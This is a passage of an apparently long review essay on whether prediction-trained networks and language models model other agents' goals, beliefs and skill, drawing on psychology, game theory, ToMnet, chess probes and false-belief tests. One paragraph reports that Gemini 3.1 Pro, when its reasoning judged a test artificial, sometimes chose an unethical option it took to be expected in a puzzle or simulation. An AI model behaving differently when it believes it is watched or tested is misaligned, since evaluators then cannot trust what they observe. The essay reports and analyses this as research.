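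*Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?* describes a control version in which the person sees everything that happens and so has no false belief. There was some evidence that participants still looked towards the place where the object had last been, which they could not have done by following a false belief. A viewer can do this by watching the object and ignoring the person.

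Failed replications can't settle whether quick belief tracking is absent or just hard to detect. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) raised this question in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* In the largest recent study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows something. The 703 adults clearly did, but the 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, however, toddlers had used an agent's goal to anticipate its actions.

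This evidence suggests that people can quickly use others' goals from an early age, and that adults can quickly use what another person sees or knows. It is much less certain whether they quickly use another person's false beliefs. Most of these experiments tested whether people track mental states without being asked, which only indirectly tests what they do in a hurry. The two that varied the time available support different conclusions.

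### What a simulation is worth

A predictor that can choose how much computation to use has to decide whether an accurate forecast is worth the computation it takes. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, they each gain $25,000. If she trusts Bobble but it has told the AI to steal, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything.

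Without simulation, the only stable outcomes are ones in which Bobble would probably steal and Alice walks out. Now suppose that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. A new equilibrium appears, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and trusts blindly otherwise. In thousands of dollars, her two options are then worth the same:

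$$\underbrace{0.93 \times 25 - 0.07 \times 100}_{\text{trust blindly}} \;=\; 16.25 \;=\; \underbrace{0.93 \times 25 - 7}_{\text{simulate first}}.$$

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When a player sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the information must raise her expected payoff by exactly as much as the act of simulating lowers it. She would always simulate if the gain were larger than the loss, and never if it were smaller.

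In this game, Alice never simulates Bobble if doing so costs more than $20,000. At any price between zero and $20,000, she simulates five times out of six, because that is the rate at which Bobble gains nothing by cheating more or less. As the price falls within that range, Bobble cheats less. Cheaper computation therefore won't necessarily lead predictors to emulate their opponents more, at least where the opponents adjust.

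The result also helps explain when cues are enough. Suppose Alice can cheaply check Bobble's record with other customers, and infers from it that the chance of Bobble cheating is only 1%. Running the AI would then save her an expected $1,000 but cost $7,000. Emulation is worthwhile only if less demanding methods leave real uncertainty about the other agent and the answer would change what one does. Neither condition holds for a hare that will run from any fox that comes close, whatever the fox's plans.

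The model leaves out the option that matters most for the time-pressure argument, which is a cheap but imperfect description of Bobble's goals. Alice can only buy a perfect forecast or none, so the game can't show how such a description would compare with either. The game also gives the forecast a price in money rather than a delay, and under a deadline a forecast that arrives late is worthless.

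### From deadlines to depth

The nearest equivalent of a deadline for a base model in training is the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. In the LessWrong post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days on much of the text on the internet, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 has to predict it "in 200 serial steps or however many layers it's got".

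Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He was replying to the idea that a system trained on human text has no reason to become cleverer than the people who wrote it. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer might choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a predictor is given 8,633 first and would have to factorise it to predict 89.

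This example also shows a limit of agent description. A predictor that has inferred what the writer is doing can predict that the next number will be prime, but not which prime it will be. Emulating the writer doesn't help either, because she began by choosing the primes, and a predictor that followed the same steps would probably choose different ones.

Yudkowsky thinks that most of the work in predicting someone's next word is generally figuring out exactly who is talking, and that this is harder than being that person. He compares it to predicting how a flint will chip, which people don't do mainly by acting like a flint. Because predicting a person and being one are different tasks, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

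Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the post's conclusion about the ceiling on ability is correct but its reasoning is faulty. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. (*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes nearly the same comparison.) Kulveit argues that, without limits on resources, the GPTs' task and the brain's are about equally hard. GPTs and people differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limitations. Both have to allocate a limited amount of computation.

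Yudkowsky observes that a GPT is trained to predict human errors, and that a mind can predict someone's mistakes without being prone to them. Kulveit distinguishes random mistakes, which no realistic predictor will foresee, from systematic ones, which are often simplest to predict by emulating the process that produced them. He thinks limited resources can push a network towards thinking as a person would, or towards predicting the person's output in a very inhuman way.

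Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do well at a GPT's task. Kulveit agreed that training on human text does not cap ability at the human level, but still denied that Yudkowsky's comparison of the two tasks showed this.

Kulveit's point seems more useful for the question of internal structure, because one has to look at a network's limits to say what it will learn. Log loss would reward a network for factorising large numbers, just as a lottery would reward a person for predicting the winning numbers, but we can't infer much from either reward about what the network or the person can do.

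### What fixed depth selects for

Suppose a chess player spends an hour on a move and has one thought a second, each building on the one before. Reproducing these 3,600 thoughts in order would take far more than 200 serial steps. The comparison is rough, since a thought is not equivalent to a layer and a network may immediately recognise a pattern that took the player several minutes to see. But a forward pass can't contain a long chain of reasoning unless the chain can be shortened. It therefore can't fully emulate an author who needed such a chain, but it could still do shallow planning, and some chess networks do appear to look a few moves ahead.

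The limit applies to the number of layers, but each layer can check thousands of patterns at once, so a large collection of rules need not take more serial steps than a small one. Fixed depth therefore doesn't penalise the kind of structure that researchers found in Othello-GPT, which has many separate detectors for legal moves. The number of parameters limits how many rules a model can have.

Inferring a goal can also be a shallow computation. For the walker in the corridor, the odds depended only on how many steps she had taken each way. Attention can combine information from many earlier tokens at once, so a transformer could count a thousand steps in about as many layers as it needs for ten.

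A transformer also gets a limited version of the fencer's head start. While it reads the opening of the story about Linda and David, its early layers could infer that Linda doesn't know about David's ambition. At later tokens, its later layers could retrieve this through attention and use it. But the model can't keep refining the inference indefinitely, because the chain of computation behind a prediction can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the story is. Othello-GPT can't update its board move by move for the same reason.

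Emulating an author's long deliberation also improves prediction less than the hours spent on it suggest. Once the winning move is known, most of the tokens in a chess column are easy to predict, so the hour of thought matters mainly where that move first appears. If emulation saved four bits at one token in every ten thousand, it would lower the average loss by 0.0004 bits per token. A model might still learn to do this eventually, but only after learning larger improvements that take less computation.

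Fixed depth therefore acts like a deadline in that it discourages long emulation and allows goal variables, which a network can infer in a few layers and use in a few more. But it allows surface statistics just as readily, since predicting directly from a cue takes even fewer layers. If a language model represents David's ambition instead of relying on thousands of phrases about lukewarm references, it must be because the variable takes up fewer parameters or works in stories that the phrases don't cover. Both reasons come from the compactness argument, and time pressure doesn't strengthen either of them.

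### Reasoning on the page

Some authors write out their reasoning. Suppose a chess columnist explains that pushing the pawn loses a rook and that the knight has no safe square, which leaves only the bishop. When a network processing the column has to predict the move, most of the reasoning is already in the text. The network has to supply only one step at a time, and each step gets its own forward pass. Training on such text rewards a network for predicting how people get from one thought to the next, which takes much less depth than reaching the conclusion unaided.

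The limit is also looser when a language model takes its own outputs as input. A model that performs 200 serial steps per token can perform up to 200,000 in sequence over a thousand tokens. Cleo Nardo, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, suggests that a network making a single prediction is unlikely to have agency, and that the process of repeatedly sampling from it is more likely to have it.

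This has little effect on the selection pressure on a base model, because during training the network can't write notes before it predicts the next token of someone else's text. It matters more for current assistants, because developers train many of them to write out their reasoning before they answer and score them on the answer. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that the abilities of a system trained only to predict human text had become an academic question by 2024, since developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback.

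An assistant predicting a chess player's next move can write out her options, reject the ones that lose a piece and settle on the move she would choose. The emulation is spread over hundreds of forward passes, with the intermediate steps stored in the text, so no single pass has to contain a planner.

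## Agents that are hard to forecast or that predict back

In *How are simulators and agents related*, Kralisch assumes that selection pressure is strongest on predictions that matter and are hard to get right. But difficulty alone creates no pressure, since a fair coin flip is as hard to predict as any two-way outcome and no model can learn to do better than chance. The pressure to model an agent depends on how much of the error in predicting it can be reduced.

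### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ben tosses his coin to choose, a predictor forecasting his moves has an average loss of at least one bit per round, however much it knows about him. If he instead repeats a winning move 70% of the time and switches after a loss equally often, a predictor that has learned this habit has an average loss of only 0.88 bits, as with the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Modelling Ben therefore lowers the predictor's loss by 0.12 bits per round.

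Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace opponent modelling back to fictitious play, in which each player assumes the other's strategy matches the frequencies of their past moves. If Ben shows heads half the time overall, fictitious play forecasts 1/2 and loses one bit. To save the 0.12 bits, a predictor has to use Ben's last move and whether it won, which takes only a table with four entries. Reducible loss therefore creates pressure for a better model of Ben, but not necessarily for one that contains his goal.

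As with the walker's doors, the goal starts to matter when circumstances change. If the players swap roles, so that Ben now wins when the coins match, a table based on whether the coins matched will give the wrong forecasts. A table based on whether Ben won, which is already a crude description of his goal, will still work.

A learner can also fail to eliminate reducible loss. If Ben takes his moves from the binary digits of pi, a predictor that computes the same digits will have almost no loss. But gradient descent works through small improvements, and a partial method for computing pi predicts his moves no better than chance. A network might therefore train on Ben's moves indefinitely and still lose one bit per round.

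Log loss and winnings also reward different things. If Ann knows Ben's habit, she wins 70% of rounds and gains 40p per round on average. If his habit were weaker, at 60%, she would gain 20p, which is half as much, but the predictor's saving would fall to a quarter, from 0.12 bits to 0.03. For a small bias $\varepsilon$ away from 1/2, the two rewards per round are approximately

$$\text{bits saved} \approx \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,\varepsilon^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pounds won} = 2\varepsilon.$$

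A player therefore has more reason than a text predictor to track faint tendencies.

### Unpredictable prey

In *Protean Behaviour* (1988), the biologists Peter Driver and David Humphries studied animals that benefit from being unpredictable. They named such behaviour after Proteus, the Greek sea god who kept changing shape to escape capture. A hare zigzags when a fox chases it, and some moths tumble erratically when they hear a bat. On this account, the irregularity is an adaptation. Foxes can learn hares' habits and use them to catch the hares, so hares with fewer habits survive more often.

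If so, a hare may be hard to predict because evolution has removed many of the patterns a better model could have captured. This weakens Kralisch's premise, since modelling the prey that is hardest to forecast may bring the least benefit.

A simple game shows how far this can go. A hare runs either to its burrow or into the open, and the fox has to commit to one direction. If the fox guesses wrong, the hare escapes. If it guesses right, it always catches the hare in the open but only half the time near the burrow. When the hare runs to the burrow with probability $p$, the fox's chances of a catch are

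$$0.5\,p \ \text{ (burrow)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-p \ \text{ (open)}.$$

The hare does best at $p = 2/3$, where the fox's chance of catching it is one in three whichever way the fox goes. Any other value would give the fox a better option. At $p = 2/3$, knowing $p$ does not help the fox. A predictor that watches the chases and is scored on log loss still has a reason to model the hare, because learning that $p$ is 2/3 and not 1/2 saves it 0.08 bits per chase.

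Real animals may not reach this balance. In "Protean Primates" (1997), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to social life, arguing that as primates became better at predicting one another, selection also favoured the ability to be unpredictable. People are bad at making up random sequences, but Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found in 1992 that they do better when playing a game like matching pennies than when an experimenter asks them for a random sequence. A model predicting human opponents therefore probably has some reducible loss, but less when someone stands to profit from predicting them.

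Unlike prey fleeing a fox, most writers want to be understood, which gives them a reason to be predictable. Even a mystery novelist who hides the murderer usually leaves clues. Protean (evasively unpredictable) behaviour is therefore a smaller obstacle for a text predictor than for a fox.

### The social brain hypothesis

Kralisch's premise about how often animals need to predict other animals resembles the social brain hypothesis, which holds that human intelligence developed largely to deal with complex social life. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 LessWrong post, combines this with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people are unusually good at learning from one another. The post concludes that social and general abilities reinforced each other as they evolved.

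The main evidence for the social brain hypothesis is that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups, as the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported in 1992. Later studies have weakened this evidence. DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size while measures of sociality did not. In the same year, Powell, Isler and Barton linked brain size to diet and the size of an animal's range but found little effect of group size. They also found that results varied between datasets, which casts doubt on all such comparisons, including those that link brain size to diet.

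Diet and social life could both help explain the growth of human intelligence. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* acknowledges that some primates live in large groups but never went through a similar growth in intelligence, and suggests that their diets could not supply the energy such brains need. Group size is also a poor measure of the need to predict others, since an animal in a large herd may only have to follow its neighbours.

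A better reason to expect animals to model their companions is that they meet the same individuals repeatedly. A baboon can use what it learns about a rival's temper for years, while a hare may meet a particular fox only once. But even firm evidence that social life enlarged primate brains would not show whether those brains represent goals and beliefs or store many cues.

### Predicting a predictor

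Predicting an agent poses a different difficulty when that agent is also making predictions. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives an example from chess. A player leaves a piece undefended, and her opponent misses it. She decides to leave it there for another turn and moves quickly and casually, because a long pause might alert him that there is something to think about. She is predicting what he will infer from her behaviour. If he suspects that her speed is a pretence, she may need to predict that too, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely.

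According to Albrecht and Stone, the usual remedy is to stop at a fixed depth. At the bottom, the program assumes some simple forecast for one player, such as equal probabilities for all moves. It then works out the other player's best response, the first player's best response to that, and so on up to the move it has to make. For matching pennies, suppose the bottom assumption is that Ben will show heads:

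| Depth | Expectation | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Ben shows heads |
| 1 | Ben will show heads | Ann shows heads |
| 2 | Ann will show heads | Ben shows tails |
| 3 | Ben will show tails | Ann shows tails |
| 4 | Ann will show tails | Ben shows heads |

At depth 4, Ben makes the same move as at depth 0, so an observer can't tell from the move alone how deeply he thought. Ann does best by thinking one step further than Ben, and more depth than that doesn't necessarily help her. If Ben simply shows heads, for example, she wins at depth 1 and loses at depth 3.

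In the Recursive Modeling Method, a well-known version of this approach, an agent that is uncertain about another player predicts what that player would do under each of several possible models, then weights the predictions by the models' probabilities. With five models at each level, three levels produce 125 branches, so researchers have looked for ways to prune branches that hardly affect the agent's choice. A later extension handles sequences of decisions in which the agents see only part of their surroundings. Its lowest level treats the other agents as noise.

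Such a hierarchy therefore rests on something simpler than an agent. A commenter on *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that, because computation is limited, modelling oneself and others has to end in a rough guess that takes little computation about what each would do. Surface statistics can supply that guess.

People don't seem to need many levels of reasoning about each other. Albrecht and Stone report that Camerer and colleagues fitted a recursive model to a large collection of human play and found an average depth of 1.5. The model assumes that depths follow a Poisson distribution, so this average puts about 81% of players at depth two or less. In separate tests of artificial agents on repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, levels beyond two brought no significant benefit. A predictor of people may often have to represent what one person expects another to do, but it will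 rarely gain much from representing deeper levels.

### When everyone predicts

Rupprecht and Vural (2016), in *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, simulated what happens when many agents reason this way at once. 5,000 agents move around a square and consume a resource that spreads out over time. The simple agents move in the direction the resource increases fastest. The predictive agents first calculate what would happen if everyone did that and plan their routes accordingly. They then recalculate the future with the new routes and repeat, adding a level of recursion with each pass.

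The predictors did better than the simple agents only while they were a minority. They lost their advantage when they numbered about 1,850 with the shorter range of foresight, and about 1,650 with the longer one. When all the agents were predictors, looking further ahead made their forecasts less consistent and reduced how much they consumed.

The cause is similar to the one in Ann and Ben's case. A predictor forecasts that a smaller patch of resource will be neglected and heads for it, but its neighbours do the same. On the next pass they all foresee the crowd and choose somewhere else. Small random disturbances to the agents' movements did not break this pattern.

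The simulation shows that mutual prediction can make forecasts worse, but it doesn't show how a learning agent would respond. Rupprecht and Vural programmed every predictor with the same rule and gave each one full knowledge of the situation, including who else was predicting. A learning agent might learn to sometimes pick a patch at random, which would spread the crowd out. Rupprecht and Vural also acknowledge that a better method of calculation might find consistent forecasts where theirs did not.

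### Forecasts that stay true

Another approach is to look for a forecast that remains correct after everyone has taken it into account, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose that in matching pennies, Ann and Ben both accept that Ben will show heads with probability 0.7. Ann should then always show heads, so Ben should show tails, and the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of 1/2 gives neither player a reason to deviate. Its loss is one bit per round, which the players cannot reduce even if they predict each other as well as possible.

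Other situations have more than one fixed point, which gives a predictor more to learn. Two people who approach each other in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right, and each convention is a fixed point. A predictor that learns which convention they follow can reduce its prediction loss by one bit.

It is generally hard to guarantee that learners will reach such a forecast. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, start from a theorem that a Bayesian predictor's forecasts converge to the truth if it initially gave the true hypothesis some probability. For Ann, the true hypothesis is Ben's actual strategy, which depends on his hypotheses about her. The grain-of-truth problem is that it is hard to ensure each player's list of hypotheses includes the other's actual strategy. If Ben adds Ann's strategy to his list, his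 best strategy may change to one missing from hers. If Ann then adds that strategy, her own best strategy may change, and so on.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, so it can represent agents that are predicting it in turn. The result applies to idealised agents that start with a range of possible worlds including every computable one, and it does not show how to write such a predictor as a program.

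They see a practical counterpart in a transformer trained on records of agents who predict one another. The transformer never gets stuck in the regress, because it doesn't simulate the agents simulating each other. It can learn from the records how such encounters usually go. If its forecasts are imperfect, writing out a few levels of reasoning may help, but this adds only computation, not new information about the agents.

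### Whether this calls for a model of oneself

To predict someone who is predicting you, you need some idea of what they expect you to do. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat itself as part of the world it models and forecast its own actions along with what it will observe.

Their other reason is that similar agents tend to act alike. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A system that treats its choice as independent of its twin's will defect. One that recognises the similarity can take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its twin will cooperate too. (Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to act on such evidence.)

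This connects with the compactness argument, in which agents on the grid took fewer bits to describe if they shared a planner. A predictor that gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions will therefore favour those in which agents share mechanisms, so evidence about one agent is also evidence about the others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor weighting worlds by simplicity will not treat its own behaviour as wholly independent of its surroundings.

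However, the self-model that mutual prediction requires can be quite simple. Ben bases his expectations on the moves he has seen, so Ann mostly needs a record of those moves and a guess at how he interprets them. The chess player needs to know that a long pause looks suspicious, but she doesn't need to understand how she chooses her moves. An agent has a stronger reason to develop a detailed self-model when it predicts a near-copy of itself, because its own decision process is then the best available guide to the copy's.

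### Training on prediction and training on reward

A base model in training is like someone reading a transcript of Ann and Ben's game. It may need to represent what Ann expects of Ben, but it does not need to represent what either of them expects of it, because neither responds to its forecasts. Its training data will include text about language models, but it can learn to predict that text as it would text about any other subject. The argument for a self-model therefore applies to systems that interact with the agents they predict.

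*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on reward in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players choose between cooperating and defecting 100 times. In half its games, each agent faced another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed table of five probabilities for cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the opponent's play what it was facing.

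The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. They defected when the researchers told them who their opponents were or trained them only against another learner. The proposed explanation is that an agent that adapts during a game can be exploited. A new agent trained against an adaptive agent with frozen weights learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

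These results are good evidence that varied opponents select for agents that can infer an opponent's strategy during a game. They are weaker evidence for agent description, because the fixed opponents had no goals or beliefs to represent. Ben's 70% habit is much like one of these opponents' probability tables, which an agent could estimate by counting. Weis and colleagues examined the agents' behavior but did not probe their activations.

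One of the two training methods combines prediction with reward. A sequence model learns to predict the agent's own actions together with its observations and rewards. After a history $x$, the agent then chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta Q(x,a)},$$

where $p$ is the sequence model's forecast, $Q$ is an estimate of future reward obtained by running the model forward, and $\beta$ sets how much reward counts. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent does whatever the model predicts it will do. If the model gives cooperating and defecting equal probability, and cooperating promises one more unit of reward, setting $\beta$ to 1 raises the probability of cooperating to 0.73. The model then trains on the games that result, so it learns to predict an agent that reward has shaped. It predicts itself because the researchers included its own actions in the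 data.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* makes a similar argument about assistants, but attributes the pressure to the training that comes after the base model. This training rewards answers that people like, so it favours models that track what users want and what they expect of the model. The post's main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests where Gemini's reasoning described the situation as artificial, its behaviour depended on what kind of artificial situation it inferred. It avoided the unethical option if it inferred a trap, but might treat that option as expected, and therefore acceptable, if it inferred a puzzle or a simulation.

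The post interprets this as a model of what the experimenters expect. But Gemini could instead have learned which behaviour goes with which kind of scenario, without representing anyone's expectations. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the scenario the same and varying only what its designer is said to expect.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested self-prediction more directly by training language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had information about itself that the records did not provide. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Because the researchers trained the models specifically for self-prediction, the experiment shows that models can learn it,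 but not that ordinary training as an assistant teaches it.

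## Evidence that predictive models represent other agents' beliefs, goals and skill

Researchers have found variables that represent agents' goals, beliefs and skill inside several networks trained on prediction. In some of these networks, changing the variable changes the prediction to match. The clearest evidence about goals comes from small networks that predict how agents move around a grid. The evidence from base language models is mostly about what characters believe, and less about what they will do as a result.

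### Goals on a grid

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet that predicts the behaviour of agents on an 11 by 11 grid. Each grid has walls and four coloured objects in random places. Each agent has its own reward for reaching each object and a small penalty for every step, and it takes the route with the highest total reward. ToMnet receives an agent's moves in a few past grids, but not its rewards, and predicts what the agent will do in a new grid.

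One part of ToMnet condenses each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. A second part does something similar for the current episode, and a third part makes the prediction:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\text{past episode } j), \qquad \hat{p}(\text{action}) = h(\text{current grid},\, e_{\text{char}},\, e_{\text{mental}}).$$

When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited $e_{\text{char}}$ to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, those that preferred the same object were close together. This happened even when ToMnet had to predict only the agent's next step. Surface statistics are an unlikely explanation, because the objects change places from one grid to the next, so a record of which way an agent usually goes would be useless.

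However, ToMnet's design made a goal variable easier to find. Everything it learns from an agent's past has to pass through $e_{\text{char}}$, so the information about the goal had to be there, and the prediction had to depend on it. With more complicated agents, an $e_{\text{char}}$ of two numbers was too small to predict well, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could see hardly any structure in one of eight. When they added a penalty on the amount of information in $e_{\text{char}}$, separate numbers came to represent the type of agent and its preferred object. A predictor trained without that penalty might hold the same information in a form that nobody can interpret.

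ToMnet also represented agents' habits. Some agents could see their surroundings but had no memory, and ToMnet sorted these into two groups the researchers hadn't known about. One group followed walls on the left and the other on the right. As the compactness argument would suggest, the network kept whatever helped it predict the agent, whether that was a goal or a habit.

### False beliefs on a grid

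In a harder version, each agent sees only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it and must visit a particular square before going to its favourite object. When it reaches that square, there is a 10% chance that the four objects swap places. If the swap happens out of its sight, the agent heads back to where the object used to be. ToMnet receives the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent misses.

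Rabinowitz and colleagues arranged scenes in which an agent saw its favourite object and then had to walk away from it. In some scenes, the object was then swapped with another. Agents who could see the swap usually stopped heading back, while those who couldn't see it carried on. The model, ToMnet, predicted both patterns, even when its training had included no swaps. But its predictions did not change sharply at the edge of the agent's view, and it predicted that even swaps well out of sight would have some effect.

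ToMnet could produce this result in at least two ways. It might record where the agent last saw the object, which would be a registration in Apperly and Butterfill's sense. Or it might have learned that distant squares have little effect on an agent's next move, so a distant swap would matter little even if ToMnet kept no record of what the agent had seen. The blurred boundary fits the second explanation slightly better.

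A further experiment makes a single rule about distance a less plausible explanation of ToMnet's predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents with different fields of view, so it had to infer each agent's range of sight from its past behaviour. It correctly predicted that short-sighted agents would miss swaps that long-sighted ones would notice. A rule about distance would need a different setting for each agent, and that setting would already describe what the agent can know.

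Another version of ToMnet reported the agents' beliefs explicitly. The researchers trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those statements. This shows that such beliefs can be inferred from behaviour, but not that a network trained only to predict behaviour would infer them.

ToMnet's test agents were new, but they came from the same populations as its training agents. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, set a different kind of test, based on what infants expect of agents. As *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes it, each episode has eight scenes that show how an agent behaves, followed by a ninth in which it does something plausible or implausible. The predictor should rate the plausible ending above the implausible one. To do this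 consistently, it has to expect that an agent will

- move efficiently towards its goal, unless it has behaved otherwise before;
- go for the kind of object it went for before;
- have preferences of its own, which other agents need not share;
- choose an object it can reach over one it can't;
- take intermediate steps, when these are needed to reach the goal.

Predictors trained on videos of agents fell short of infants here, and also in a 2023 comparison by Stojnić and colleagues. So learning to predict what agents do on screen does not reliably produce even these simple expectations. The 2022 paper proposes a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer each agent's hidden traits across scenes. Its designers built in that structure by hand, so the model is evidence about which description of an agent is useful, but not about whether a network would learn that description from prediction alone.

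### Skill at chess

Most online chess players have an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. Chess games therefore come with a label for skill that gridworlds lack. Estimating a player's rating would help a model predict their moves, because beginners are more likely than strong players to leave their queen where it can be taken.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model to predict records of chess games one character at a time. The records did not include the players' ratings. He then fitted a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35.

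Karvonen's first attempt to predict White's rating shows why controls matter. A probe on an untrained network with random parameters was off by only 215 points on average. Most of the ratings were so close together that a probe could do fairly well by predicting a rating near the middle. He therefore switched to an easier but more informative task, classifying White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. A probe on the trained network did significantly better at this than one on the random network. Karvonen also reports that in the final layers, the estimate of skill influences which move the network selects.

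This result suggests that training on prediction alone can lead a network to track an agent's skill. But the variable it tracks could be quite simple, such as a running count of blunders, which would separate these two groups of players well. The choice of opening might also separate them, since strong players know more theory. The random network controls for information that a probe can pick up from the game record without any training, but not for cues that a trained network has learned to detect. Testing players who make few mistakes because their opponents never set them any problems could help distinguish a count of blunders from a richer representation of skill.

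### What an author is trying to convey

A text predictor has to account for authors as well as the characters they write about. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the text much as the author's own state would. Besides his toy encyclopedia, he offers one example each of beliefs, desires and intentions from earlier research.

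The evidence for intentions comes from a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single number in its internal state tracked whether a review was favourable. On film reviews from another website, this number matched the positive or negative rating 92% of the time, though the network had seen no ratings in training. When the researchers fixed the number at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews respectively, which shows that it used the number. However, a count of words such as "love" and "refund" would behave in nearly the same way. Sarcastic reviews would help to distinguish a representation of the reviewer's attitude from a word count, because in them the attitude and the tone of the words differ.

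Andreas cites a study of text adventures and laboratory instructions as evidence that language models represent beliefs. Linear probes read the state of objects from two pretrained language models, BART and T5, with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the representation of a beaker to make it empty, the models never went on to write an instruction to pour from it. This is good evidence that the models represent the state of objects, but weaker evidence that they represent anyone's beliefs about those objects, because the narrator's beliefs always match the facts.

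The evidence about desires comes from questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. Language models answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful, and below 20% after examples full of conspiracy theories. The researchers changed only the prompt and did not look inside the models, so the models may represent what the speaker wants, or they may have learned that some styles of writing go with accurate answers.

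Andreas acknowledges that these cases concern narrow parts of an agent's state. They also leave out false beliefs, where what an agent believes differs from the facts.

### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists test this in children with stories like the following one, which researchers now also give to language models. A man puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. He comes back and wants the wine. The text then stops just before the place where he looks, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

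$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})}.$$

The figure should be positive in this story and negative in a version where the man watches Marta move the wine.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with public parameters on 192 passages of this kind. Each passage mentioned both places twice, and the passages varied which place came first and which came last, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the most recent or most frequent one. In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction when the character's knowledge changed. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, including the 13-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better.

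That base model's score is less impressive when broken down by the wording of the passages. At the end of some passages, the man "thinks the wine is in the", and at the end of others, he "goes to get the wine from the". Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 at many points during its training. By the end of the main phase of training on text, the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored above chance on false beliefs only if the passage contained a word like "thinks". Without such a word, they scored systematically below chance, which means they usually predicted that the man would go to the fridge.

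The larger model's accuracy also fell suddenly, late in training, on passages where the man had seen the wine being moved and the text said where he "thinks" it is. The model seems to have learned that "thinks" often signals a mistaken belief. This is reasonable to learn from text, since writers have less reason to mention what a character thinks when the belief is true. Trott and colleagues found that people have this bias to a similar degree. But this surface statistic produces correct answers about false beliefs whether or not the model has worked out what the man saw.

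Rivière and colleagues tested this further by asking instead about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so always knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the garage. It was also more likely to give Marta the wrong belief in stories where the man had a false one, as if it had mixed up the two characters' beliefs. The model was good at identifying where the wine was at the start and at the end, and it learned this before it improved on beliefs. But it could not reliably identify who had put the wine in the garage, which is needed to understand why that person would look there.

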